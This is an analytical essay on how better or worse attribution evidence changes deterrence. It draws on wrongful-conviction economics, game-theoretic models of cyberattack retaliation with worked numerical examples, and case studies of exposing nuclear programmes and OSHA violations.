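Legal scholars had already debated whether mistaken punishment weakens deterrence, and the traditional view is that it does. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, argues that accuracy "increases the returns to being innocent". In Posner's model, committing a crime raises a person's expected punishment by (p_g − p_i) × S, where p_g is the chance of punishment for a guilty person, p_i is the chance for an innocent one and S is the sentence. With a sentence worth 100 and chances of 60% and 10%, the increase is 50. If the innocent also faced a 60% chance, it would be zero.

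Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, credit Ivan Png with showing in 1986 that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both reduce deterrence. In this account, a person offends if the gain exceeds (1 − ε_A − ε_C) × p × f, where p is the chance of detection, f is the fine, and ε_A and ε_C are the rates of wrongful acquittal and wrongful conviction. The two errors have equal effects in the formula, but Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found in a laboratory test that wrongful convictions had the stronger effect. A state that makes such errors has to detect more offenders to achieve the same deterrence. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) studies the social value of reducing such errors, and Polinsky and Shavell cite it for the conclusion that spending money on accuracy can be worthwhile.

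Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that this reasoning combines two different mistakes. A speed camera may measure a car's speed wrongly, which is a mistake about the act, or the police may misread a number plate in the photograph, which is a mistake about identity. A driver who keeps to the limit can still be fined because of a faulty speed measurement. But the risk of receiving someone else's fine is the same whether or not one speeds, so it does not affect the decision to speed. Similarly, a person who decides not to rob a bank cannot be wrongly convicted of *that* robbery, because it never takes place.

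The cutoff formula shows where Posner and Lando are each right. False alarms appear in it directly, as π₀(s), because they are the punishment risk that an actor runs by staying peaceful. Posner's effect is that more false alarms lower the cutoff even if the defender remains just as willing to punish. For example, if false alarms pointing to B doubled from 5% to 10%, B's cutoff would fall from 0.275 to 0.25. The chance that A's attacks point to B does not appear directly in B's formula, which is Lando's point.

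Misidentification does affect B's cutoff through rᵢ(s), the chance that the defender punishes B after a given signal. Suppose the share of A's attacks that point to B rises from 20% to 30%, because some that used to go unnoticed now look like B's work. If the defender still punished B after half of such signals, B would suffer about 15 mistaken punishments for A's attacks instead of 10, and its cutoff would stay at 0.275. But only 60 of the 110 signals pointing to B now come from B's attacks, so suspicion falls to 55%. The defender is less sure that B attacked and punishes it less often, which is the only reason B's cutoff drops to 0.24 and B attacks more.

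Lando's argument omits this doubt because it takes the rate of correct convictions as given. Baliga and colleagues note that the traditional economics of law assumes a court that can commit to a rule in advance and does not care, after the crime, whether it convicts the guilty or the innocent. Those assumptions are reasonable for a camera system that issues fines automatically, but they poorly describe a government deciding whether to retaliate against another country.

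Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, raise a different objection, that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, the fine is $50 and the chance of convicting an offender is 50%, so crime is worthwhile for anyone who gains more than $25 from it. If a 10% risk of mistaken identity lowers the chance of correct conviction to 40%, the threshold falls to $20. The mistake weakens deterrence in this direct way only if investigators would otherwise have identified the offender. If they would otherwise have found nobody, the offender would have escaped punishment anyway, and Lando's reply still holds apart from the effect of doubt.

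Lando recognises that a wrongful conviction can end an investigation that might have found the offender, but he expects this to lower the chance of punishment only slightly. Even if 10% of offences led to wrongful convictions, and correcting each one gave a 30% chance of catching the real offender, eliminating them all would raise the chance of punishment by only three percentage points. He concedes that the effect could be larger when an offender deliberately frames someone else, but he considers this rare. Framing is more common in cyberattacks, where investigators have repeatedly found false flags.

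Both sides also identify cases where mistakes increase deterrence. Posner notes that if courts readily convict anyone with a criminal record, people have more reason to avoid a first offence, though he guesses that inaccuracy usually weakens deterrence overall. Lando adds that a driver who distrusts speed cameras may stay well below the limit. The attribution model excludes this kind of caution, because its actors choose only whether to attack and cannot make themselves look less suspicious.

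Some evidence suggests that doubt softens punishment in real courts. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, compared American defendants who were later exonerated with other convicted defendants. The exonerated had originally received lower sentences, and among them, sentences were higher where the evidence had looked stronger, for example because of a false confession. They may not be typical of the wrongly convicted, since someone managed to reopen their cases. But the pattern fits the model of Baliga and colleagues, in which rᵢ(s) can stand for the severity of punishment as well as its probability.

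## Better evidence that weakens deterrence

Theorem 3 requires that B never faced punishment after the old signal and that nobody else faces it after the new one. For each condition, Baliga and colleagues give an example showing that the result can fail when that condition doesn't hold. In both examples, the defender's forensic methods improve in an obvious sense, but attacks become more frequent.

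### Detecting attacks that could be someone else's

In the first example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the attackers. The numbers are invented. On each occasion, Israel has an opportunity to attack, Saudi Arabia has one, or neither does, each with probability 1/3. There are no false alarms. Iran gains 1/4 from punishing a guilty country, so its retaliation threshold is 75%.

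Four-fifths of Israel's openings are worth 1 to it, as much as it would lose if punished, and the rest are worth 1/2. Half of Saudi Arabia's openings are worth 1 and the other half are worth 1/4. Iran then improves its detection of Israeli attacks, and the table shows how the evidence changes.

| What happened | Null signal | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
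| Saudi Arabia attacks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel attacks, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel attacks, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the evidence improves, Israel attacks on 240 out of 900 occasions and Saudi Arabia on 150. Israeli-looking evidence follows 160 of Israel's attacks and 50 of Saudi Arabia's, so when Iran sees it, the probability that Israel attacked is 76%, just enough for Iran to punish Israel. Saudi-looking evidence can come only from a Saudi attack. Attacking therefore adds 2/3 to Israel's risk of punishment and 1/3 to Saudi Arabia's, so both countries pass up their less valuable opportunities to attack.

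After the improvement, Iran notices every Israeli attack, but the 80 it used to miss now look Saudi. Saudi Arabia carried out only 50 of the 130 attacks that look Saudi, so Iran's suspicion of Saudi Arabia in these cases drops from 100% to 38%. Its suspicion of Israel is 62%, and neither is high enough for Iran to punish either country.

Saudi Arabia now runs no risk of punishment, so it uses all 300 of its openings. That doubles the number of Saudi attacks that look Israeli, from 50 to 100, so when the evidence points to Israel, Iran's suspicion of Israel falls to 62%. Iran then stops punishing Israel too, and Israel starts using every opening. Once both have adjusted, Iran's suspicion of either country stays below 75%, whatever the evidence.

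| Signal | Suspicion of Israel, before | Suspicion of Saudi Arabia, before | Suspicion of Israel, after | Suspicion of Saudi Arabia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null signal | 13% | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| Evidence looks Israeli | 76% | 24% | 67% | 33% |
| Evidence looks Saudi | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Israel and Saudi Arabia now attack at every opportunity, up from 4/5 of opportunities for Israel and 1/2 for Saudi Arabia. Total attacks rise from 390 to 600, and retaliation stops.

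The collapse is so complete partly because Iran's initial suspicion, 76%, is just above its 75% threshold. If the threshold were 35%, Iran would respond to evidence that pointed to Saudi Arabia by punishing both countries. Israel would then face more risk than before and Saudi Arabia would face no less, so neither would attack more. But a government might find it hard to justify retaliating against two countries for one attack.

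GhostNet, an infiltration of government and commercial networks around the world that investigators traced to China in 2009, is a real case with this kind of evidence. Baliga and colleagues recount that the investigators' report listed the Chinese state as a possible culprit, along with criminals, patriotic hackers and another state working from inside China. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate. A defender that found more intrusions like this one would have more to investigate but would be no more willing to punish.

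One could object that Iran's evidence did not really improve, because Iran lost what had been an unmistakable sign of a Saudi attack. This objection does not apply to the second example.

### A missing mark

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one source of evidence as more informative than another if people using it can achieve any result they could achieve with the other, whatever decision they face and however bad each mistake would be. After an improvement of this kind, called a Blackwell improvement, the defender could recover its old evidence by discarding detail from the new.

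Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Until then, its best evidence was that an attack seemed to come from North Korean servers, which could be a false alarm. Now it sometimes also finds the snippet, which proves North Korea's guilt. If it ignored the snippet, it would have the same evidence as before.

| What happened | Null signal | North Korean servers, no snippet found | Snippet found |
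|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Attack, before the discovery | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Attack, after the discovery | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

North Korea is the only attacker, always has an opportunity to attack, and gains 1/3 from doing so. The United States gains 1/2 from punishing it correctly, so its threshold is 50%. With a single suspect, this is an inspection game, a standard model of an inspector watching someone who may break the rules.

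Neither side can be predictable in this game. If the United States punished every alarm, North Korea would never attack, every alarm would be false, and the United States would have no reason to punish. If it never punished, North Korea would always attack. In equilibrium, each side acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and not acting.

Before the discovery, North Korea attacks on 300 of 1,200 occasions. Server evidence raises an alarm after 225 of those attacks and a false alarm on 225 of the 900 peaceful occasions, so suspicion after an alarm is exactly 50%. The United States punishes after two-thirds of the alarms. An attack raises the chance of an alarm from 1/4 to 3/4, so it adds 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to the risk of punishment, equal to North Korea's gain from attacking.

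If North Korea kept attacking 300 times after the discovery, 75 attacks would reveal the snippet and 150 would leave only server evidence. There would still be 225 false alarms, so suspicion after server evidence alone would be only 40%. Before the discovery, server evidence was three times as likely after an attack as without one. Server evidence without the snippet is only twice as likely, so the snippet's absence counts in North Korea's favour. Baliga and colleagues describe the American reasoning as "if this attack were really North Korea, we'd probably see that snippet", but "probably" is too strong, since the snippet turns up in only a third of the attacks that leave server evidence.

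At 40% suspicion the United States would not punish. North Korea's only risk would then be the 1/4 chance that the snippet turned up, which is less than its gain of 1/3, so it would attack more. The new equilibrium has 400 attacks. Of these, 200 leave server evidence without the snippet, matched by 200 false alarms, and suspicion is back at 50%. The United States punishes a third of the time after such evidence and always after the snippet. The attack rate has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. (The example relies on the rule that nobody is punished after the null signal. Otherwise there would be a second equilibrium, in which North Korea always attacks and the United States always punishes it, whatever the evidence.)

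The United States can punish 100 attacks with complete certainty, at a benefit of 1/2 each, but it also suffers 100 more attacks. It is worse off if the harm from an attack exceeds 1/2, which the model already assumes.

A similar inference can build up over many inspections. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a 2025 paper on auditing, clean audits improve a firm's reputation for compliance, which can weaken deterrence. In the snippet example, the inference comes from a single investigation, and North Korea can benefit from it without a record of good behaviour.

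### How often the mark must turn up

Baliga and colleagues work out only the case where the snippet turns up after a quarter of attacks. The following extension is not in their paper but uses their other numbers.

Let q be the chance that an attack reveals the snippet. Server evidence then appears alone after 3/4 − q of attacks, and a false alarm still occurs on 1/4 of peaceful occasions. If p is the attack rate, suspicion is 50% when guilty and innocent cases are equally common:

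p × (3/4 − q) = (1 − p) × 1/4

Solving this gives

p = 1 ÷ [4(1 − q)]

North Korea is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the added risk of punishment equals its gain. If r is the chance that the United States punishes after server evidence alone, this happens when q + (1/2 − q) × r = 1/3. As q rises, r must fall to keep North Korea indifferent, and it reaches zero when q is 1/3. Beyond that point, the added risk of punishment from the snippet alone exceeds the gain, so North Korea stops attacking.

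| Chance that an attack reveals the snippet | Attack rate | Chance of punishment after server evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 28% | 58% |
| 20% | 31% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 36% | 17% |
| Just under 33.3% | 37.5% | Almost 0% |
| Above 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

A forensic programme that raised q gradually from zero would therefore appear to be failing for a long time, and would look worst just before it succeeded. Someone judging it by the number of attacks might cancel it when q was 30%.

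The sudden drop to zero depends on North Korea's gain being known and always the same. If the gain is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2, with the same average, the attack rate still rises along the same curve at first and peaks at just under 40% when q is about 37%. It then falls gradually, returning to 25% when q is about 42% and reaching zero when q is 50%.

The gain does not affect the attack rate while it is rising, because the rate there is whatever keeps the defender indifferent. The gain determines only where the rise ends. A heavier penalty lowers the gain relative to the punishment, so the rise ends sooner. If doubling the penalty cut the relative gain from 1/3 to 1/6, the attack rate would stop rising once the snippet turned up after a sixth of attacks. Below that point, the heavier penalty would not change the attack rate, as in the older single-attacker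 model that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) contains the same result for a short-sighted enforcer that cannot commit to monitoring.

The early rise depends on the defender having a fixed threshold that everyone knows. If the defender is less predictable, the same discovery can have the opposite effect.

### When extra detail does harm

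Baliga and colleagues give a general condition for extra information to undermine deterrence, which is that the chance of retaliation is concave in suspicion. Each further point of suspicion then raises that chance by less than the one before.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that more informative evidence spreads beliefs out around the same average. At North Korea's old attack rate, the snippet turns a suspicion of 50% into 40% five times out of six and 100% one time out of six, which still averages 50%. The United States used to punish after two-thirds of these alarms. Now it punishes only when its suspicion is 100%, which is after one-sixth of them. In those cases the chance of punishment rises from two-thirds to 100%, the most it can be, but this doesn't make up for the fall to zero in the rest.

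Baliga and colleagues conclude from this that pursuing too much certainty is "usually a mistake", since a defender that is almost certain is already very likely to punish. That conclusion is too sweeping, because deterrence depends on how much more often the defender punishes a potential attacker that has attacked than one that hasn't. Concavity means that sharper evidence makes the defender punish less often overall, but such evidence also shifts punishment from the innocent to the guilty, which can outweigh the drop in the total.

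The running example shows how much depends on the defender. In that example, evidence points to B in 100 cases, and B is guilty in 60. Suppose investigators discover a snippet unique to B and find it in 30 of those 60. Suspicion of B is then 100% in those 30 cases and 43% in the other 70.

In that example, the chance of punishment rises in a straight line, from zero at 20% suspicion to certainty at 100%. At the old attack rates, the defender punishes B 50 times after such evidence, as often as before the discovery. But B is now guilty in about 39 of those cases instead of 30. B's cutoff rises from 0.275 to 0.37, and A's rises slightly. After both adjust, B uses 37% of its openings and A 46%, down from 50% each.

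Suppose instead that the defender always has a threshold of 58% and openings are worth twice as much, so that A and B still use half of them before the discovery. This defender used to punish B in all 100 cases, but now punishes B only in the 30 with the snippet, because 43% is below its threshold. B's cutoff falls from 0.55 to 0.30, and B uses 73% of its openings. The same snippet helps the defender that was unsure whether to act and harms the one that was already acting every time.

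For a single attacker, the cutoff formula gives a more exact condition. Let P be the overall attack rate, m(s) the frequency of signal s, β(s) suspicion after that signal, and R(β) the chance that the defender punishes at suspicion β. Then:

added risk = Σₛ m(s) × [β(s) − P] × R(β(s)) ÷ [P(1 − P)]

At the old attack rate, extra detail lowers the added risk where the product (β − P) × R(β) is concave. For the product to be concave, R, the chance of punishment, must bend more sharply than concavity of R alone requires. A publicly known threshold provides such a bend, because the chance of punishment jumps to 100% at the threshold and then stays flat.

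In The National Interest, Baliga and his co-authors gave policymakers a simpler test: a forensic innovation strengthens deterrence only if it makes the defender more willing to retaliate. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In the first version of the B snippet, the defender deters B better than before, even though it would punish B no more often at the old attack rates.

### Whether clearer evidence against one actor emboldens the others

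In the Iranian example, Saudi Arabia started attacking more after Iran got better at detecting Israel because the newly detected Israeli attacks looked Saudi. The example therefore does not show that making one actor easier to catch generally encourages others to attack. If the newly detected attacks had looked Israeli, suspicion of Israel after such evidence would have risen to 83% at the old attack rates, and Saudi-looking evidence would still have proved Saudi guilt. Israel would have had no net gain from attacking, even at its best opportunities, and Saudi Arabia would have had no reason to attack more.

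The others can also become bolder indirectly, if the new evidence leads the first actor to attack more. With the 58% threshold, A goes from using 50% of its openings to 53% because B's extra attacks give it cover, even though B's snippet doesn't resemble A's work. A would not get this cover if the snippet had deterred B.

Clearer evidence against one actor emboldens the others only if it also makes the evidence against them less clear, or if it leads the actor it concerns to attack more. Neither can happen under the conditions of Theorem 3. In the running example, correcting mistakes about B made A attack less.

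The theorem assumes that the evidence about everyone else stays as good as before. If a government improved its evidence about B by moving analysts away from A, A's attacks could become harder to identify, and A might well attack more because the evidence about A had worsened.

### Why the defender cannot ignore the extra detail

Someone making a decision alone can never be worse off with more information, because they can always ignore it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) contrasts this with games in general, where more information can hurt some or even all players. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) also notes that a player may prefer noisier information. This can happen because other players respond to what a player knows, and their response can hurt that player more than the information helps.

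The United States would like to promise to ignore the snippet, because if it kept punishing after two-thirds of all server alarms, with or without the snippet, North Korea would attack no more than before. But North Korea would not believe the promise. Suppose an alarm comes in, the analysts find no snippet, and suspicion is 40%. Punishing brings a benefit of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.6 from the risk that North Korea is innocent. Any attack has already happened, so punishing cannot deter it. The United States therefore does better by holding back, and North Korea can predict this.

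*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that when a principal, such as an employer, can learn about an agent's performance more easily, the principal's threats can become harder to carry out. In the model, better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less credible, which weakens the agent's incentives.

A defender that could commit to a response rule in advance would not have this difficulty. It could keep its old rule, responding to alarms the same way with or without the snippet, and the attack rate would not change. Since that option is always available after a Blackwell improvement, the improvement cannot make such a defender worse off.

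A defender that can commit to a punishment rule can usually do better than keep the old one. Without the snippet, a committed United States could stop North Korea from attacking by promising to punish after slightly more than two-thirds of server alarms. Over 1,200 peaceful occasions there would be 300 false alarms, and it would punish North Korea by mistake about 200 times. With the snippet, it could stop the attacks with only about 100 mistaken punishments, by promising to punish every time it found the snippet and after slightly more than a third of the other alarms. The snippet therefore halves the number of mistaken punishments needed for full deterrence when the defender can commit, even though it raises attacks by a third when the defender cannot.

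This kind of commitment is demanding. In the standard model, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains, the player who commits cannot backtrack, and the other player sees the commitment before acting. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it as a natural part of the theory. The benefit can be large. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), where an inspector has a limited number of visits, committing to a random schedule is enough to keep the other side from breaking the law while any visits remain.

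Governments can achieve some of this. Baliga and colleagues mention military doctrines with penalties for commanders who depart from them, and "pre-delegation", which lets commanders retaliate without asking civilian leaders first. Both make it harder to reconsider after an attack, even when there is good reason to hold back. Promising to punish a country that is more likely innocent than guilty would also be hard to defend in public.

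A committed defender also should not simply punish more after every signal. In another example from the same paper, an ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not an attack has occurred, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack. Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender never punishes after the ambiguous signal but punishes three-quarters of the time after the strong one, and attacks fall by half. Punishing after the ambiguous signal does not deter attacks, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. Baliga and colleagues use this result to argue against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, which would require retaliation on very weak evidence.

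Courts come closer to this kind of commitment, because the standard of proof exists before the crime. *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2020) measures deterrence much as Posner does, by the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. Better evidence deters more people if it raises the guilty person's chance while the law holds the innocent person's fixed. But if the standard follows the median voter's preferences, it can change as the evidence improves. For serious crimes, voters in the model tolerate fewer wrongful convictions as accuracy rises, and the paper finds that greater accuracy can then leave society worse off.

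## Who must know about the evidence

The results so far assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. In the snippet example, North Korea attacks more after the discovery because it can predict that the United States will hesitate whenever the snippet is missing. If North Korea hadn't heard of the discovery, it would keep attacking on 300 of every 1,200 occasions.

The United States would still gain from the discovery. Without the snippet, it punishes North Korea after 150 attacks and, by mistake, on 150 peaceful occasions. If it keeps the snippet secret, it punishes only the 75 attacks that reveal the code and never punishes by mistake. Baliga and colleagues note that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only make the defender better off, since it cannot change how often they attack.

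Evidence that attackers don't know about cannot deter them. In the example with attackers A and B, suppose half of B's unnoticed attacks start to leave evidence pointing to B. If B knows this, it ends up using 42% of its openings instead of 50%. If B doesn't know, it still attacks 100 times in 600 occasions, and the main change is that the defender correctly punishes about 38 of those attacks instead of 30.

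Even if the defender keeps the code snippet secret, North Korea could notice from experience that attacking has become worthwhile. Before the defender has the snippet, North Korea faces punishment after half of its attacks and on a sixth of the occasions when it stays peaceful. With the secret snippet, it faces punishment after a quarter of its attacks and never when it stays peaceful. Baliga and colleagues consider complete ignorance among attackers less realistic, and expect their results to hold when attackers have only an imperfect idea of what the defender can see.

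American policy on nuclear forensics, which traces radioactive material to its source, treats openness as part of deterrence. Congress found in the Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act that a "robust and well-known capability" to identify the source of nuclear material could deter proliferators and push the owners of storage sites to guard them better. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) also treats the ability to identify a covert attacker as a separate requirement from the knowledge that identification will follow.

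### Revealing the ability without the method

An attacker that knows how a method works can try to evade it. Suppose the snippet turned up after 40% of attacks. In the simplest version of the example, where North Korea's gain is always 1/3, that would be enough to stop it from attacking. But if North Korea knew which code identified it, it could delete the code, and its attack rate would return to 25%. Another country could also copy the code into its own attacks, and the snippet would no longer prove that North Korea was responsible.

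The United States would do best if North Korea knew that it would probably leave an identifying trace but didn't know what the trace was. How much a defender can safely reveal depends on how hard the trace is to remove. A hacker can change a keyboard setting in seconds, but a smuggler can do much less about the composition of stolen uranium. This may be one reason officials are fairly willing to publicize nuclear forensics.

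A defender could announce that its evidence has improved without explaining how, but a defender with poor evidence could say the same. Welburn and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which the defender makes claims about its power to retaliate. Demonstrating that power would be more convincing, but cyber weapons mostly rely on flaws that the target hasn't found, and using a weapon gives the target a chance to fix the flaw.

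In the game, the defender is either strong or weak, and only the defender knows which. It sends the attacker a free message claiming to be strong or weak. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. A strong defender does more damage when it retaliates, and also gains more from retaliating correctly.

The defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium, because if attackers believed every message, either the strong or the weak defender would gain by lying. The messages can still be partly informative. The model's deterrence result relies on an equilibrium in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one only sometimes does. In one numerical example from *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt 2019), an earlier version of the paper, such messages lower the attack rate from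 77% to 72%.

In a second example, they raise it from 26% to 73%, and yet the defender is slightly better off. Its average payoff goes from −0.260 to −0.249, on a scale where an attack without retaliation costs it 1. The defender in this example is strong 32% of the time, and the model's formulas give the rest of the picture:

| | Uninformative messages | Partly informative messages |
|---|---|---|
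| Attack rate after a claim of strength | 26% | 96% |
| Attack rate after an admission of weakness | 26% | 31% |
| Share of retaliation that is mistaken | 60% | 14% |
| Payoff of a strong defender | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Payoff of a weak defender | −0.26 | −0.31 |

In this case, a defender that has claimed to be strong always retaliates, regardless of the evidence. The attacker expects punishment even if it stays peaceful, so it has little reason to hold back. The defender still ends up slightly better off, because there are fewer mistakes and more attacks come when the defender is strong.

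This is a fragile basis for a policy. The gain is about 4%, it goes entirely to strong defenders, and it requires a government to retaliate without regard to its evidence. The model also has several equilibria, and there is no reason in the model to expect this one. Still, the example shows that a defender's welfare and how often it is attacked can move in opposite directions when mistaken retaliation does it serious harm.

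### When to accuse and when to keep quiet

A victim that has identified its attacker must also decide whether to blame it publicly. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model this decision as a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, either because the victim can strike back or exposure would damage it politically. The victim is knowledgeable if it can attribute the attack convincingly and knows whether blame would hurt the attacker. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable but can only estimate the chance that the victim is knowledgeable. A victim that isn't knowledgeable can only estimate the chance that the attacker is vulnerable.

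Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain of g. Blaming an invulnerable one only costs the victim, perhaps by exposing how little it can do. The cost is c for a knowledgeable victim and a larger amount, C, for one that made the accusation on thin evidence. Silence has a cost too, because the public may demand a response. That cost is N for a knowledgeable victim and a smaller amount, n, for one that can plead uncertainty. A victim that isn't knowledgeable should therefore blame the attacker if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above

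v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

If g is 40, C is 60 and n is 10, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises n, the penalty for silence, to 30, the threshold drops to 30%, even though the evidence is the same.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. When the attacker is invulnerable, the victim should blame it only if silence would do the victim more harm than a futile accusation, and should otherwise tolerate the attack. Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Syria did not immediately accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility under construction, and why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to put pressure on it. After the theft from the Democratic National Committee, growing public pressure made silence more damaging, and the United States blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much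 effect there.

An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the evidence. A vulnerable attacker compares its gain from attacking, G, with its loss from being blamed, l. If G is smaller than l and the victim seems ready to blame it, the attacker stays peaceful. If the victim seems unsure, the attacker has to estimate the chance that the victim is knowledgeable, and it holds back if that estimate is above G/l. With a gain of 40 and a loss of 100, an estimate above 40% is enough to prevent the attack, even if the victim actually knows nothing.

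Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. This is right for invulnerable attackers but hard to reconcile with their own result for vulnerable ones, since a better reputation for attribution could push the attacker's estimate above 40%. They also find that relations between two rivals would be more stable if both improved their attribution. When only one side can attribute attacks, the other is an easy target and may strike first because it has little to lose.

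### How exposure can embolden others

In the attribution model, better evidence emboldens attackers by making the defender less willing to punish. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes a separate route, which starts when an enforcer publicises a violation. Under the paper's "pessimism mechanism", other states learn that rule-breaking is more common than they thought, so they expect less disgrace if they break the rules themselves. Under its "threat mechanism", a state that learns of a rival's weapons programme may start one of its own for protection. Both mechanisms can operate even when everyone is certain who is guilty.

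Their model has an enforcer that can see violations, a state A that may commit one, and a state B that cannot see what A has done. If the enforcer exposes A, A either backs down or carries on and takes the punishment. Exposure works well if A backs down, because B sees the rule upheld and no longer faces a threat from A. It also does little harm if B would comply anyway. The enforcer should conceal the violation only when both A would carry on and the news would lead B to break the rules.

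Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes active after the norm against proliferation took shape in the late 1960s. They used declassified American documents to code whether US officials expected each country to give in and whether they expected others to follow its example. They also checked whether the United States had shared its intelligence or hidden it.

| | Officials expected the country to comply | Officials did not expect it to comply |
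|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: exposed | Argentina, Brazil: exposed |
| High risk that others would follow | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990: exposed | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: concealed |

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that more distant countries would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Israeli prime minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the weapon secret. The New York Times reported it the next year, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that officials had authorised the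 leak.

The United States expected Brazil to resist pressure too, but still exposed its nuclear programme. Argentina was the country most likely to imitate Brazil, but the two were talking and neither expected the other to build a bomb. South Korea's neighbours were far more likely to react, but the United States had great leverage over Seoul. Washington threatened to cut military aid and loans, consulted possible nuclear suppliers, and leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended its formal weapons programme in December 1976.

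All 13 cases fit the prediction, and some obvious alternative explanations fit less well. India and Iraq were not American allies, so the United States was not simply protecting its friends. It also did not hide every programme it could not stop, since it exposed those of Argentina and Brazil. Carnegie and Carson admit that Pakistan's case has other possible explanations. They also define publicity broadly, to include telling other governments in private.

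The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but weaker evidence that the officials were right, because nobody can observe what Egypt or Japan would have done if the United States had announced that Israel had the bomb.

Some experimental evidence supports the pessimism mechanism. In *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2020), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues found that participants who knew of no social tie to their peers copied the violations they saw but not the compliance. Those who knew they were socially close to their peers copied both, and compliance stopped eroding. Governments know a good deal about each other, so it isn't clear which group they resemble.

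Once states realise that an enforcer hides some violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm against programmes that don't exist. The enforcer can't credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break the promise whenever it finds a violation that it can't reverse. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international inspectorate with less discretion could reduce this problem, though it would also expose the violations most likely to spread.

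### When publicity improves compliance

The best evidence for publicity comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases across the country about violations with penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so any difference in how their neighbours behave afterwards is likely to come from the publicity.

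An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a smaller effect extended as far as 50 kilometres and that fewer workers were injured. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* shows fewer violations for up to three years, though the estimates for some periods are imprecise.

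These press releases announced both a violation and a large fine. Other employers learned that OSHA was catching and punishing offenders, and they had reason to fear bad publicity themselves. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine. In the nuclear cases that the United States concealed, publicity would instead have revealed a violation that nobody could reverse. A safety violation at one factory also doesn't threaten the factory next door, so the threat mechanism hardly applies.

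Publicity also needs an audience that can act on it. Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that compliance improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson argues that bad publicity gives workers leverage, which unions help them use. A government that names a foreign hacker without penalising them, or giving anyone else a reason to do so, is more like OSHA in a weakly unionised area.

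### What allies, courts and rivals need

Allies may have to share the cost of sanctions, so they need enough detail to judge the accusation for themselves. The accuser can often give them this detail privately to protect its methods. Officials at an event described in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* placed attribution on a spectrum that includes quieter forms than public naming. But allies know that governments have reasons to exaggerate their forensic ability. When the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, outside experts were sceptical until the FBI released more evidence. Allies can trust a secret finding more readily if they have already tested the method, or if their own intelligence points the same way. For nuclear forensics, The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* recommends building international acceptance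 of the science as well as advertising the capability.

A criminal court needs evidence against a particular person, and the defendant must normally be able to challenge it. A prosecutor therefore often has to explain how investigators obtained the evidence and why it is reliable, which may teach other attackers how to avoid being caught the same way. To protect a secret source, a government may prefer to prosecute on weaker public evidence, or not at all.

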